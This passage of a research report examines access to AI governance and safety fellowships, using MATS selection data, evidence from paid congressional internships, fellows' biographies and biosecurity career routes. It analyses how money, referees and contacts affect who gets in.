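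For *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 tenure-track academics in eight disciplines at American universities. They found that academics are up to 25 times as likely as other people to have a parent with a PhD, and that the rate nearly doubles at prestigious universities. Because PhDs are rare, most professors could still have parents without one.

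A parent's doctorate is also a poor measure of wealth. A lecturer's daughter may have grown up with no more money than a plumber's, but she has probably heard at home how people choose a supervisor and which doctoral programmes pay their students. She may also have gone to better schools or liked the idea of research. The survey is good evidence that background matters in academia, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from money.

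### What happened when Congress paid its interns

The US Congress has twice paid for internships from a dedicated fund. From 1973 to 1994, a House programme made two-month paid internships available to every member's office (Eckman, 2025, *Internships in Congressional Offices*). By the late 2010s, few House members paid their interns. Pay Our Interns, a campaigning non-profit, found that 8% of Republican members and 3.6% of Democratic members did so (cited in Education Week, 2018).

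Congress then set aside $8.8 million to pay interns in the House, or $20,000 per member, and $5 million for those in the Senate, as reported in The Texas Tribune's *All Texans in Congress now have money to pay interns. Will they?* (2019). About 90% of offices used the money in 2019, according to The Independent's *Paid internships in Congress can be life-changing*.

The sociologist James Jones led a study of whom congressional offices hired as paid interns in that first year. White students were 76% of the paid interns and 52% of American undergraduates, according to his *Written Testimony of Dr. James R. Jones* (2021). Black students were 6.7% of the interns and 15% of undergraduates, and Latino students were 7.9% and 20%. Jones's own summary of the study in The Conversation, *Internships in Congress overwhelmingly go to white students*, gives the white share of undergraduates as 56%, but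 the gap is large on either figure.

The money may still have made a difference. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress's Paid Internships*, Congress doesn't collect demographic data on its staff, and offices don't have to disclose anything about unpaid interns. There is therefore no baseline, and an even larger share of the unpaid interns in earlier years may have been white. Jones's figures also cover race, not socioeconomic status, which he asked Congress to start recording for interns. That data would show whether poorer students were getting in.

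The payments were also small. The average total stipend was about $1,613 in the House and $1,987 in the Senate, according to a Pay Our Interns press release that appears in Jotup's *Pay Our Interns*. A House member's $20,000 would cover 12 average House stipends or four of $5,000, but even $5,000 is less than a quarter of what GovAI pays for three months in Washington. Someone with no savings or family there probably couldn't have taken a $1,613 internship, so the programme is a poor test of what a living wage would do.

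Offices also continued to choose their own interns. Nearly half of the interns they paid had attended private universities, double the national share. Roll Call's *Racial gap persists among Capitol Hill interns* (2021) compares American University with Howard, a historically Black university that is also in Washington. Howard has almost the same national ranking as American, and its political science department has its own director of internships, yet its students don't have the same foothold in Congress. Contacts in the offices are a plausible reason, since neither location nor ranking explains the difference.

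The fund may also have affected the jobs that interns hoped to get. Core entry-level posts in House members' offices fell 16%, from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, according to Omar Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. Meanwhile, the ratio of interns to staff doubled from one for every ten in 2020 to two for every ten in 2025, when more than 5,750 people interned in these offices. Awan, whose company compiled the data, suspects that offices with flat budgets are using interns in place of junior staff. The timing fits, but tight budgets might have cut the junior posts anyway.

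Awan found that only 13% of House interns since 2009 have stayed or come back. Yet in a 2020 survey cited by Jones, over half of congressional staff said they had started as interns. An internship can therefore be almost a requirement for a congressional job, even though most interns don't go on to one. Something similar could happen in AI governance if funders keep adding fellowships faster than employers add permanent posts.

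### What carries over to paid fellowships

The TFA experiment is most relevant to the weeks before a fellowship starts. A fellow who has to pay a deposit before the stipend arrives is in a similar position to a new teacher. A few hundred pounds, or part of the stipend in advance, could decide whether someone with credit card debt accepts the place. The money wouldn't change most fellows' decisions, so a programme could limit the cost by asking who needs it.

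Loans are a riskier way to fund the job search after the fellowship. TFA's teachers had two years of salary ahead of them, and repaid their loans in 18 monthly instalments that began six months after they started teaching. Ruth starts her fellowship in June, so on the same terms she would owe her first instalment in December, a month before the think tank starts to pay her. If she had borrowed $10,000 to live on, each instalment would be about $556. She could manage a month's delay, but if no job came she would have no salary to repay the debt from. A grant avoids this risk. Field's result also suggests that paying people's costs at the start would attract more of them than promising to cancel a loan later.

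Rothstein and Rouse's result applies more to the jobs after a fellowship than to the fellowship itself, because $1,750 a week isn't low pay for a new graduate. Debt could still make people choose a law firm over a think tank when the stipend ends. The effect is probably weaker in England, where student loan repayments depend on income. The estimate of 5 to 6 points comes from students at one university choosing their first jobs, so we can't use it to predict how many 29-year-old lawyers would make the same choice.

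The research on unpaid internships applies to only part of Ruth's route. She keeps her salary while she volunteers for the taskforce, so parental money matters much less than it would during a full-time unpaid summer internship, but it matters a great deal once her stipend ends. The AI governance fellowships also take open applications, unlike most British internships, though people still have to find out about them.

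Congressional internships affect AI governance more directly, because FAI's fellowship and GovAI's part-time course recruit people who already work in government, and some of them started as interns. Many of today's senior staff probably started in Congress when most House offices didn't pay interns. Stipends for mid-career fellows can't help people who gave up on politics at 20 because they couldn't afford a summer in Washington.

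## How much do contacts and affiliations count in selection?

The gap between Howard and American University suggests that contacts help people get into Congress, but it doesn't show how much. The data on AI safety fellowships are better. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses of applications to MATS, the research fellowship that rejected yeedrag after 22 hours of work. In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two groups.

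The analysis, dated 10 May 2026, appears to be an internal working document. It has no named author, was written to improve selection for the next round, and uses application records that outsiders wouldn't normally have. It gives the first name of the person responsible for labelling the references, and MATS lists someone with that first name as running its applications. The size of the round also matches the 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026*. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

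### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out the roughly 10% who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then scored the remaining applications against a rubric, and about 60% of those went no further. Those who remained applied to particular mentors, or to small groups of mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors gave some of them work tests or interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS offered places to 126 of the 189 people ranked and put the rest on a waiting list.

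The table uses the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* The empirical track is for people who run experiments on AI systems.

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
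| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

MATS made 126 offers, but the offers for the five tracks add up to 186 because many people applied to more than one track. The 17 offers in policy and strategy went to people who had chosen that track, but some of those people may have got a place with a technical mentor. At most 37 people who had chosen a governance track received an offer, and fewer if some had chosen both governance tracks.

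MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted their offers. It counts 1,059 people at the mentor stage, while the other analysis counts 804. This discrepancy doesn't affect the number of offers, but it makes success rates at the mentor stage less certain.

### Referees from inside the field

Each applicant could name up to two referees, and an AI system sorted the referees into types by workplace. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares applicants who named a given type of referee with those who didn't.

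| Where the referee works | Applicants with such a referee | Share ranked by a mentor | Share of all other applicants ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
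| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The gap for AI safety referees is too large to be due to chance in a group of 250. But such a referee isn't required, since 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked didn't have one.

The result for government referees matters most for AI governance, but the text associates them with a lower chance of success while the table shows a higher one. Mentors ranked only 18 of the 147 applicants who had a government referee. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%, so a government referee might help a good deal or make no difference.

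Because of confounding, these gaps don't show how changing referees would affect an applicant's chances. Something else, such as experience in the field, affects both who has a certain kind of referee and who succeeds. A partner at Ruth's law firm would count as "other industry", the only type of referee in the table associated with a lower success rate. If Ruth named her supervisor from the Arcadia Impact taskforce instead, she would probably move to the top row. But her chances wouldn't jump from 4.4% to 19.6%, because her essays, skills and experience would be the same.

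Some of the confounding comes from 412 applicants with no referee on record, many of whom were eliminated before they had to complete a full application. Mentors ranked only three of the 412. All 412 count as people without an AI safety referee, which lowers that group's success rate. Excluding them raises the rate from 7.2% to 8.9% and reduces the advantage of a government referee from 3.9 percentage points to 2.0. The same problem probably explains why mentors ranked 11.8% of applicants who had a referee whose workplace the AI system couldn't identify, but 8.5% of the others.

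The scoring also favoured applicants with contacts, though indirectly. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the mark for research skills by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks in everything would therefore get 100% with directly relevant experience and 80% with distant experience. People who have worked on AI safety are more likely both to keep the full mark and to know someone who can vouch for them. They would have done better at this stage without any help from their references, which reviewers saw only at the mentor stage.

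References on their own only weakly predict who succeeds. Predictive accuracy can be measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Among empirical applicants at the mentor stage, the number and types of referees together have an AUC of 0.63. The score from the previous stage predicts success a little better, with an AUC of 0.68.

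Among applicants who had already passed both earlier stages, having an AI safety referee, used alone as a predictor of success, has an AUC of 0.57. This means the share with such a referee was about 14 percentage points higher among successful applicants than among unsuccessful ones. Among all 2,203 applicants, the difference was 16 points. The link is almost as strong after the earlier stages, so the scoring rules can't fully explain it.

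These calculations don't adjust for skill. The model behind the 0.63 includes only information about referees, so it can't show how much referees matter between two equally good applicants. It also covers only the empirical track, and a policy mentor might treat references quite differently.

### Do these applicants turn out to be better fellows?

If referees from the field pick out better people, the fellows they recommend should do better work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tests this on 86 fellows from the previous round. Mentors gave an average of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows who had an AI safety referee and 7.31 to the other 54. Fellows with a university AI researcher as a referee scored lower than the rest, averaging 7.18 compared with 7.67. Only five fellows had a government referee, too few to draw any conclusion about them.

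Even the small advantage for fellows with AI safety referees may not reflect better research. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Someone who has already worked in the field has a head start on the last two.

Knowing whether a fellow had an AI safety referee also didn't improve predictions of mentors' marks beyond what the central reviewers' scores already provided. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in marks, with or without the referee information. The reviewers had scored motivation to work on AI safety separately, so they may already have picked up most of what having such a referee would indicate.

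This evidence is limited because only people who got in receive marks. If reviewers favour applicants with good contacts, anyone who gets in without them must be unusually strong in other ways. The two groups of fellows will then look similar even if references were informative about the applicants as a whole. Nothing else in the applications predicts performance very well either. All the features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive rounds.

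### Skill, commitment or access

A referee from the field may help because they have seen the applicant's work. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, which should make their answers easier to compare. In MATS's residency for researchers, referees can also vouch for confidential work. A mentor will probably learn more from a supervisor whose standards they know than from a professor who praises every student. People who hire made the same complaint about professors in interviews with MATS. If skill is the main reason such referees help, though, it is surprising that the type of referee added nothing to the reviewers' scores.

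A referee can also be a sign of commitment. The MATS analysis treats an AI safety referee as an easy way to check whether someone is already "in the field". Ruth earned hers with 96 unpaid hours on the taskforce, which someone with only a passing interest would be unlikely to do. But a long list of activities doesn't have the same effect. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant reported, and the count predicted ranking barely better than chance (AUC 0.525). Years of involvement did somewhat better, at about 0.60, as did a score for applicants' views on AI risks. The count is crude, since a weekend course and a year's employment could each add one, so it is weak evidence against the idea that commitment matters, but it does suggest that Ruth would gain little from another certificate.

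Access is the hardest to measure. A referee might know what a mentor wants to work on next, read a draft of the application or have the mentor's phone number. The field is small and there are about 100 mentors, so some of them must know the referees personally, but the analysis includes no data on these relationships.

Many MATS applicants apply to several mentors, so MATS could check whether mentors who know a referee rank the applicant higher than mentors who don't. The applicant's skill and commitment would be the same for both, so a consistent difference would suggest that access matters, or at least that mentors put more trust in a familiar name. To see how much a referee's employer matters, MATS could hide it from a random half of reviewers and leave the rest of the reference unchanged.

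The distinction affects whether people without contacts can catch up. They can show skill in a work test, and commitment if they can spare the time, but they still won't have a friend on the selection panel.

The analysis of mentors' marks recommends showing mentors more prominently whether an applicant has an AI safety referee. That seems like a mistake. The label records only where the referee works, so it would favour well-connected people even when their references were lukewarm. It also fits poorly with the search for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook" in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. The analysis warns against giving the label too much weight, but a mentor with a long list of applicants may do so anyway.

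### A second attempt

About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these 567 people and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Among empirical applicants at the mentor stage, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants were 1.8 times as likely to succeed there, down from 2.4 times in the full pool, but the gap grew from 9.0 to 11.3 percentage points. MATS's table therefore doesn't support the accompanying text, which attributes most of the difference to the earlier stages and plays down the role of mentors.

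Returning applicants and newcomers had almost the same average score when they reached the mentors (2.51 and 2.44), so the mentors must have responded to something the score doesn't capture. Returning applicants may write better answers to mentors' questions, or have gained research experience and contacts since their last attempt. People who came close the first time are also more likely to try again. The form didn't ask which round they had applied to or how far they got, so it's impossible to tell whether returning applicants had improved or were stronger candidates from the start.

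MATS encourages people to reapply and doesn't hold earlier rejections against them. With three rounds a year, the wait is about four months. That is easy enough for someone who still has a job, but it would use up nearly half of the nine months' savings in the earlier example. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a successful applicant estimates that the whole process took 35 to 40 hours, so a second full attempt could take another working week.

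### References and referrals in governance programmes

MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers, professors or reputable professionals are a significant sign of fit. Applicants now name two referees at the start, but MATS contacts referees for only some of those who reach the second stage.

In both London and Washington, GovAI leaves references until the last round, alongside the interview and after the paid work test. This gives someone like Ruth a chance to show what she can do before anyone asks who can vouch for her. She could still lose the place because of a bad reference, but the lack of a famous referee is less likely to stop her early on.

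ERA contacts referees while it holds second interviews, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its published steps don't include a work test, so references may make up more of the evidence in the final decision. Applicants to GovAI's part-time course for people already working on US policy submit a CV, some short answers and a video of about seven minutes, then have a 30-minute interview. GovAI doesn't list references among the steps. Neither GovAI nor ERA gives figures on how often references change a decision, so there is no governance equivalent of the MATS results.

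A referral brings a possible applicant to a programme's attention, while a reference supports someone who has already applied. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) links to a form where anyone can refer someone who might suit its fellowships. The referral form for CAIRF's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a three-month programme, offers $200 for each person who gets in. If the person hasn't applied, staff write to encourage them. CAIRF doesn't pay for people it is already in touch with, which gives referrers a reason to suggest people who are new to it.

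Earlier programmes used similar methods. PIBBSS, an AI alignment fellowship that recruited from a wide range of disciplines, offered $500 for a referred applicant who got in and $100 for one who reached an interview. One way to earn this was to be the first to tell the applicant about the fellowship. HAIST and MAIA, student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, had a form for suggesting people to invite to an AI governance workshop in Washington.

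Referral schemes are mainly advertising. CAIRF puts referred candidates through its normal application process and promises them no advantage on its form. But people tend to refer those they know, so a graduate with friends in the field may get a personal email urging her to apply, while an equally able graduate without such friends may never hear of the programme. Publishing the share of applicants and fellows who came through referrals would show how much this matters.

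### Does a famous university help?

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports the level of applicants' degrees but not where they studied, so it has no results on university prestige. In the summer 2026 round, 35% of applicants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 32% a master's and 8% a doctorate. These add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the answers are apparently missing, and even the degree figures need caution. GovAI's and ERA's application pages don't break down applicants by university either.

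The successful applicant who spent 35 to 40 hours on MATS had a degree from the University of Virginia, which they don't consider a top school, and no machine learning experience on their CV. Eight of the nine groups of mentors they applied to rejected them, and the ninth, at OpenAI, accepted them. The applicant thinks they got the interview mainly because of an essay on a research idea. But they also had a published mathematics paper with a well-known co-author, which they suspect helped, and a place on a master's course in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, one of the leading universities for computer science. Their case is therefore weak evidence that people can get in without any prestige.

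### What fellows take away

People also gain contacts through fellowships. In MATS's 2025 survey, 123 former fellows answered questions about their careers and how the programme had helped.

| How MATS helped | Former fellows who chose it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

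According to the text accompanying the table, skills came up less often than connections and credentials, but skills rank first in the table. The claim holds only if the CV, connections and references are counted as one category. Even then, one person may have chosen all three, so the combined count doesn't show that more people credited contacts and credentials than skills. Most respondents were also engaged and successful alumni. Someone who left the field after failing to find a job would have had little reason to reply.

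In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS asked more directly about job applications. Of 72 former fellows, 49% said the programme had helped by improving their skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognise. More than half had met a mentor or adviser there, and 63% had met someone to do research with.

ERA also offers to write letters of recommendation for its alumni. But not everyone leaves a fellowship with useful contacts. In the 2024 survey, 15% of fellows reported making none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations.

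## Who enters through AI fellowships?

Fellows who finish a programme without a job can apply to another programme, and Chris Clay's LinkedIn data give an idea of how many do. Of 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both, for a total of at least three fellowships each.

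| Programme | Fellows in the dataset | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
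| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because Clay counted some people under two programmes.

Clay chose programmes that he thinks could lead directly to a job. Only about one in eight participants list an earlier fellowship, whereas most would have done one if people normally entered the field through a series of fellowships. He concludes that these programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. That would probably hold even if people left two out of every three earlier fellowships off their profiles, because the true share would still be only 37%.

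But many of these people were probably not new to the field. Someone who had taken BlueDot's course, run a student AI safety group and applied to MATS twice without success would have no earlier fellowship to list. Repeat applications are common, at least at MATS. According to MATS, 188 of the people mentors ranked in summer 2026 said whether they had applied before, and 86 of them (46%) had.

Clay was surprised that 11.1% went on to another fellowship, and he doubts that this is an efficient use of places. It may be reasonable for people who need six months of supervised research instead of three, but some may also do it to pay the rent. A fellow with no savings might take a second stipend because it starts soon, rather than hold out for a permanent post as someone with £18,000 in the bank could. Clay has no data on savings, so this explanation is a guess. The true figure is probably higher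 than 11.1%, because his dataset includes people who were still in their first programme.

ERA's fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, and the pattern at MATS was the reverse. This fits the grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which puts ERA, Pivotal, Talos and GovAI one level below MATS and IAPS. The numbers are small, though. ERA's 20.2% is 17 people, so the underlying rate could plausibly be between 13% and 30%.

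On the governance side, GovAI is the hub. Clay found 13 links between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. MATS also had 13 links with its most closely connected programme, the part-time research programme SPAR, even though the dataset has almost twice as many MATS fellows as GovAI fellows. A link can run in either direction, so some of the 13 people linking ERA and GovAI may have moved from GovAI to ERA. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers and lists four of them at GovAI, which suggests that many moved from ERA to GovAI.

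### Where fellows work later

Clay also made a quick estimate of how many alumni work in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract job details, then judged by eye which jobs counted, without a formal definition. He describes the results as directional rather than conclusive.

Clay considers his figure very close to the roughly 80% that MATS gives for its own alumni in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures depend on which jobs count. He counted 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, in non-safety roles at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable systems). A reader who thinks that safety work at these companies mainly helps them build more powerful AI would want to add their safety staff to that group.

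Clay also covers at most about half of MATS fellows (218 of 446) and two fifths of ERA fellows (84 of more than 200). People who left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship on their profiles, which would make the share who stayed look too high.

The 2025 MATS alumni survey doesn't settle the matter because its figures conflict. The cohort employment rates for its 106 respondents together imply that 95% worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier company. Those shares can overlap, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could count as both, but the accompanying summary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort. Either the rates or the summary is wrong, and a coding error seems likely.

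### Women and men at MATS

MATS has the best public data on applicants' gender. Its analysis *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers cohorts 7 to 10, the last of which is the summer 2026 round. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, though MATS had to use an approximation for cohorts 7 and 8. The totals for completed applications come from a companion MATS analysis.

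| Cohort | Gave their gender | Women as a share of these | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women as a share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 of 878 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% | 30% |
| 8 | 845 of 1,454 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 21% |
| 9 | 700 of 1,296 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% | 31% |
| 10 | 1,373 of 2,210 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 28% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of underlying rates that fit the data, overlap in every cohort. In cohort 10, they run from 6.7% to 10.2% for men and from 4.9% to 9.8% for women. Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, which is consistent with an underlying rate for women anywhere from about 2.4 percentage points lower than men's to 1.6 points higher.

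Fewer women than men therefore succeed mainly because fewer women apply. In cohort 10, 30 women passed. If women's pass rate had matched men's, about six more would have passed. If instead as many women as men had applied, with women's pass rate unchanged, about 34 more would have passed.

This doesn't rule out bias in selection. Women who apply may be better qualified on average than the men, perhaps because less confident women don't apply, in which case equal pass rates would mean reviewers held women to a higher standard. MATS's table doesn't adjust for qualifications. The gap between men and women didn't visibly change in Cohort 10, the first with a centralised, partly blinded review, but a single round could reveal only a large effect.

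About four in ten applicants are missing from the gender figures. The rise in the share of women among applicants, from 24% to 31%, is too big to be chance if those who answered are typical, but part of it could come from a change in who answers. The share of women among those who pass hasn't risen. It was 30% in cohort 7 and 28% in cohort 10, but this comparison is weak because only 14 women passed in cohort 7.

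The table's biggest limitation for AI governance is that it combines all research tracks. Three quarters of applicants in cohort 10 chose the empirical track, and the gender balance among people applying to work on policy could be quite different.

MATS also collected data on race but draws no conclusion from it. Most racial groups in a single cohort were too small to give a reliable pass rate, and many answers from cohort 9 are missing.

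MATS applicants became more formally qualified between cohorts 6 and 9, according to the programme's own table. The share whose highest degree is a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%, while the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%. MATS nevertheless concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified, which would suggest that entry is widening. The doctoral share did drop to 8% in cohort 10, but a quarter of the answers for that round are missing, and such a sudden drop looks more like a gap in the records than a change in who applies.

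*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that 84% of about 125 researchers were men and that most were under 30. The respondents were already working on technical research, and nearly all were recruited through a post on the online forum LessWrong. They are a different group from MATS applicants, roughly two thirds of whom are now men, so the lower figure does not show that the field has become less male.

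### Two governance cohorts, counted from their biographies

Governance programmes don't publish statistics like these, but some publish short biographies of their fellows. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* has 28 biographies, ten of senior fellows and 18 of ordinary fellows. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has 24, including 17 of people working on AI governance or technical governance. The table covers those 17 and all 28 from IAPS.

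A university counts if the fellow studied there, but not if they only worked there. Only each fellow's highest degree counts, whether finished or in progress. An employer counts if the biography describes a job, an internship or public office there. A fellowship counts if it was a selective AI safety or governance programme with research or a placement, which excludes courses, seminars and general policy fellowships. A few cases required judgement, so most rows could be off by one or two.

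| What the biography mentions | IAPS (28) | ERA governance (17) | Both (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Master's or postgraduate law degree | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No level of degree | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| An Ivy League university, Oxford or Cambridge | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Any university in the US or UK | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Only universities in other countries | 3 | 3 | 6 |
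| No university | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Work for a government, the military or an international body | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Work for a private company or law firm | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Another AI safety or governance fellowship | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Currently studying | 11 | 5 | 16 |

At least 16 of the 45 fellows (36%) studied at one of ten famous universities, which teach only a small share of students in the two countries. Harvard and Oxford had four each and Cambridge had three. The true number may be higher, because nine people name no university and others may have left out an earlier degree. But fellows also came from Howard, the University of Louisville, the New Jersey Institute of Technology and the University of Arizona.

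A degree from Oxford is weak evidence of how much money someone's family had. Four IAPS fellows mention named scholarships, which they may have received because they couldn't otherwise afford to study, or only because they had excellent marks. Without the applicants' biographies, it's also impossible to tell whether IAPS and ERA favour these universities or receive more applications from them.

Nine of IAPS's ten senior fellows have worked in government, the armed forces or an international body, compared with four of its 18 ordinary fellows. Ten of those 18 are students. Students can take a summer fellowship without quitting a job and return to university when the stipend ends, so they may avoid the unpaid months that cost Ruth $31,500. A fellowship could therefore look affordable to the people in it even if a 29-year-old with a salary and a lease couldn't afford to take it.

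Nine of the 45 (20%) name another AI fellowship. This is somewhat more than Clay's 12.4%, but chance could explain the difference in such a small group. Among all 24 of ERA's fellows, including the technical ones, six (25%) do, compared with 9.5% in Clay's data. Either more people now complete another fellowship before ERA, or people list fellowships more often in biographies for a fellowship's website than on LinkedIn. One of the technical fellows had already completed MATS, so people don't always do fellowships in the expected order.

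Three more of the 45 mention other ties to the community: an alignment seminar, a post running a student AI safety group, and the vice-presidency of a university effective altruism society. That leaves 33 who mention neither a fellowship nor any such tie. Some of them were already established in AI governance. Two had worked in the UK or Australian government on its AI safety institute, and another had advised the UK institute.

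The biographies rarely give a nationality. Of the 36 people who name a university, 30 studied in the US or UK, but some had moved there from elsewhere, including a lawyer who qualified in India and took a master's at Cambridge. Half of IAPS's senior fellows name no university, compared with two of the 18 ordinary fellows, probably because people with 20 years of experience prefer to describe their jobs.

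### What nobody appears to publish

One of the 45 biographies mentions the fellow's parents, who were immigrants, and one mentions having children. None mentions savings or debt. That is what one would expect of a biography, but the programmes don't appear to publish such information in any other form either. The main gaps are:

- **Family background.** Parents' education and occupations would show whether fellows come from richer families than other graduates do.
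- **Savings, family help, debts and dependants.** Together these set a fellow's runway. Savings alone would be a poor guide, as they were among Teach For America's applicants.
- **People who turned down an offer, and their reasons.** At least 18 people turned down MATS in summer 2026, and MATS doesn't separate those who took a better job from those who couldn't afford to come.
- **People who never applied.** They leave no trace in any programme's records.

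Selection bodies in other professions collect some of this information. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches medical graduates with hospital training posts in the United States, asks applicants about their childhood socioeconomic circumstances and whether they grew up in a city or the countryside, according to its *Charting Outcomes* (2024). NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026) lets anyone compare the demographics of applicants who did and didn't get a post, by specialty and over five years. On a smaller scale, New America's *Who Applied* (2025) describes the applicants to the think tank's own fellowship, including where they live and what they want to work on.

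Data on applicants can lead to changes. Research that the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, commissioned in 2021 found too few Black and minority ethnic scientists among applicants for its fellowships. The Society responded with a new four-year fellowship for researchers of Black heritage (Royal Society, 2026). Data on successful candidates alone would not have shown that the problem was in the applicant pool, as it seems to be for women at MATS.

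An AI fellowship could ask similar questions after making its decisions, so that applicants wouldn't fear their answers would count against them. Many would probably leave the questions blank, since about 40% of MATS applicants are missing from its gender data, and gender is less private than savings. Someone could learn about people who never apply by surveying people who have taken BlueDot's courses and comparing those who went on to apply for full-time fellowships with those who wanted to but didn't.

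## How does entry into biosecurity differ?

Many people enter biosecurity from a profession such as microbiology, medicine, public health or the military. They often train for longer than entrants to AI governance, but most earn something while training. Several of the best-known fellowships are part-time and suit people who already have a job.

### The main routes

A doctorate in the life sciences is the slowest route and usually takes five or six years in the United States. Suppose a student receives $40,000 a year and could have earned $60,000 in industry. Over five years she gives up $100,000, about three times Ruth's $31,500. But her income never stops, so she needs much less savings than Ruth. She also has to choose this route in her early twenties, perhaps before she has heard of biosecurity as a career. Many biologists would have taken the doctorate anyway, and for them moving into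 biosecurity may cost very little.

Doctorates have become more common in laboratory biosafety, the work of preventing accidental infections and releases. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* (Tran, 2025) found that the share of surveyed American biosafety staff with a doctorate rose from 27% in 2013 to 50% in 2024. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations' *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2021) recommends accepting experience and professional certification from younger staff in place of a doctorate.

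A biologist who wants to practise handling dangerous pathogens needs an institution with a suitable laboratory, whereas someone entering AI governance can write policy papers at home. American rules from 2002 also require background checks for work with the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. InterAcademy Partnership's *Fellowship for Scientists in the Peaceful Use of Biology and Biosecurity* offers up to 20 scientists from countries that receive development aid two months' training at laboratories in Italy, India, South Africa or China. The stipend in Italy is €1,500 a month, with travel and health insurance but nothing for family members, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans. BWC ISU, the UN office that supports the treaty against biological weapons, asks governments to report which nominees they endorse, so applicants may need a contact in a ministry.

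Public health is a more gradual route, because a doctor or epidemiologist can move towards outbreak preparedness without leaving the health service. Johns Hopkins University also has a health security track in its doctorate in public health. In 2027 its Center for Health Security will give up to two students on that track $10,000 each, from a Coefficient Giving grant, for research on catastrophic biological risks. Only current students qualify, so the award may change what they study but won't help anyone enrol.

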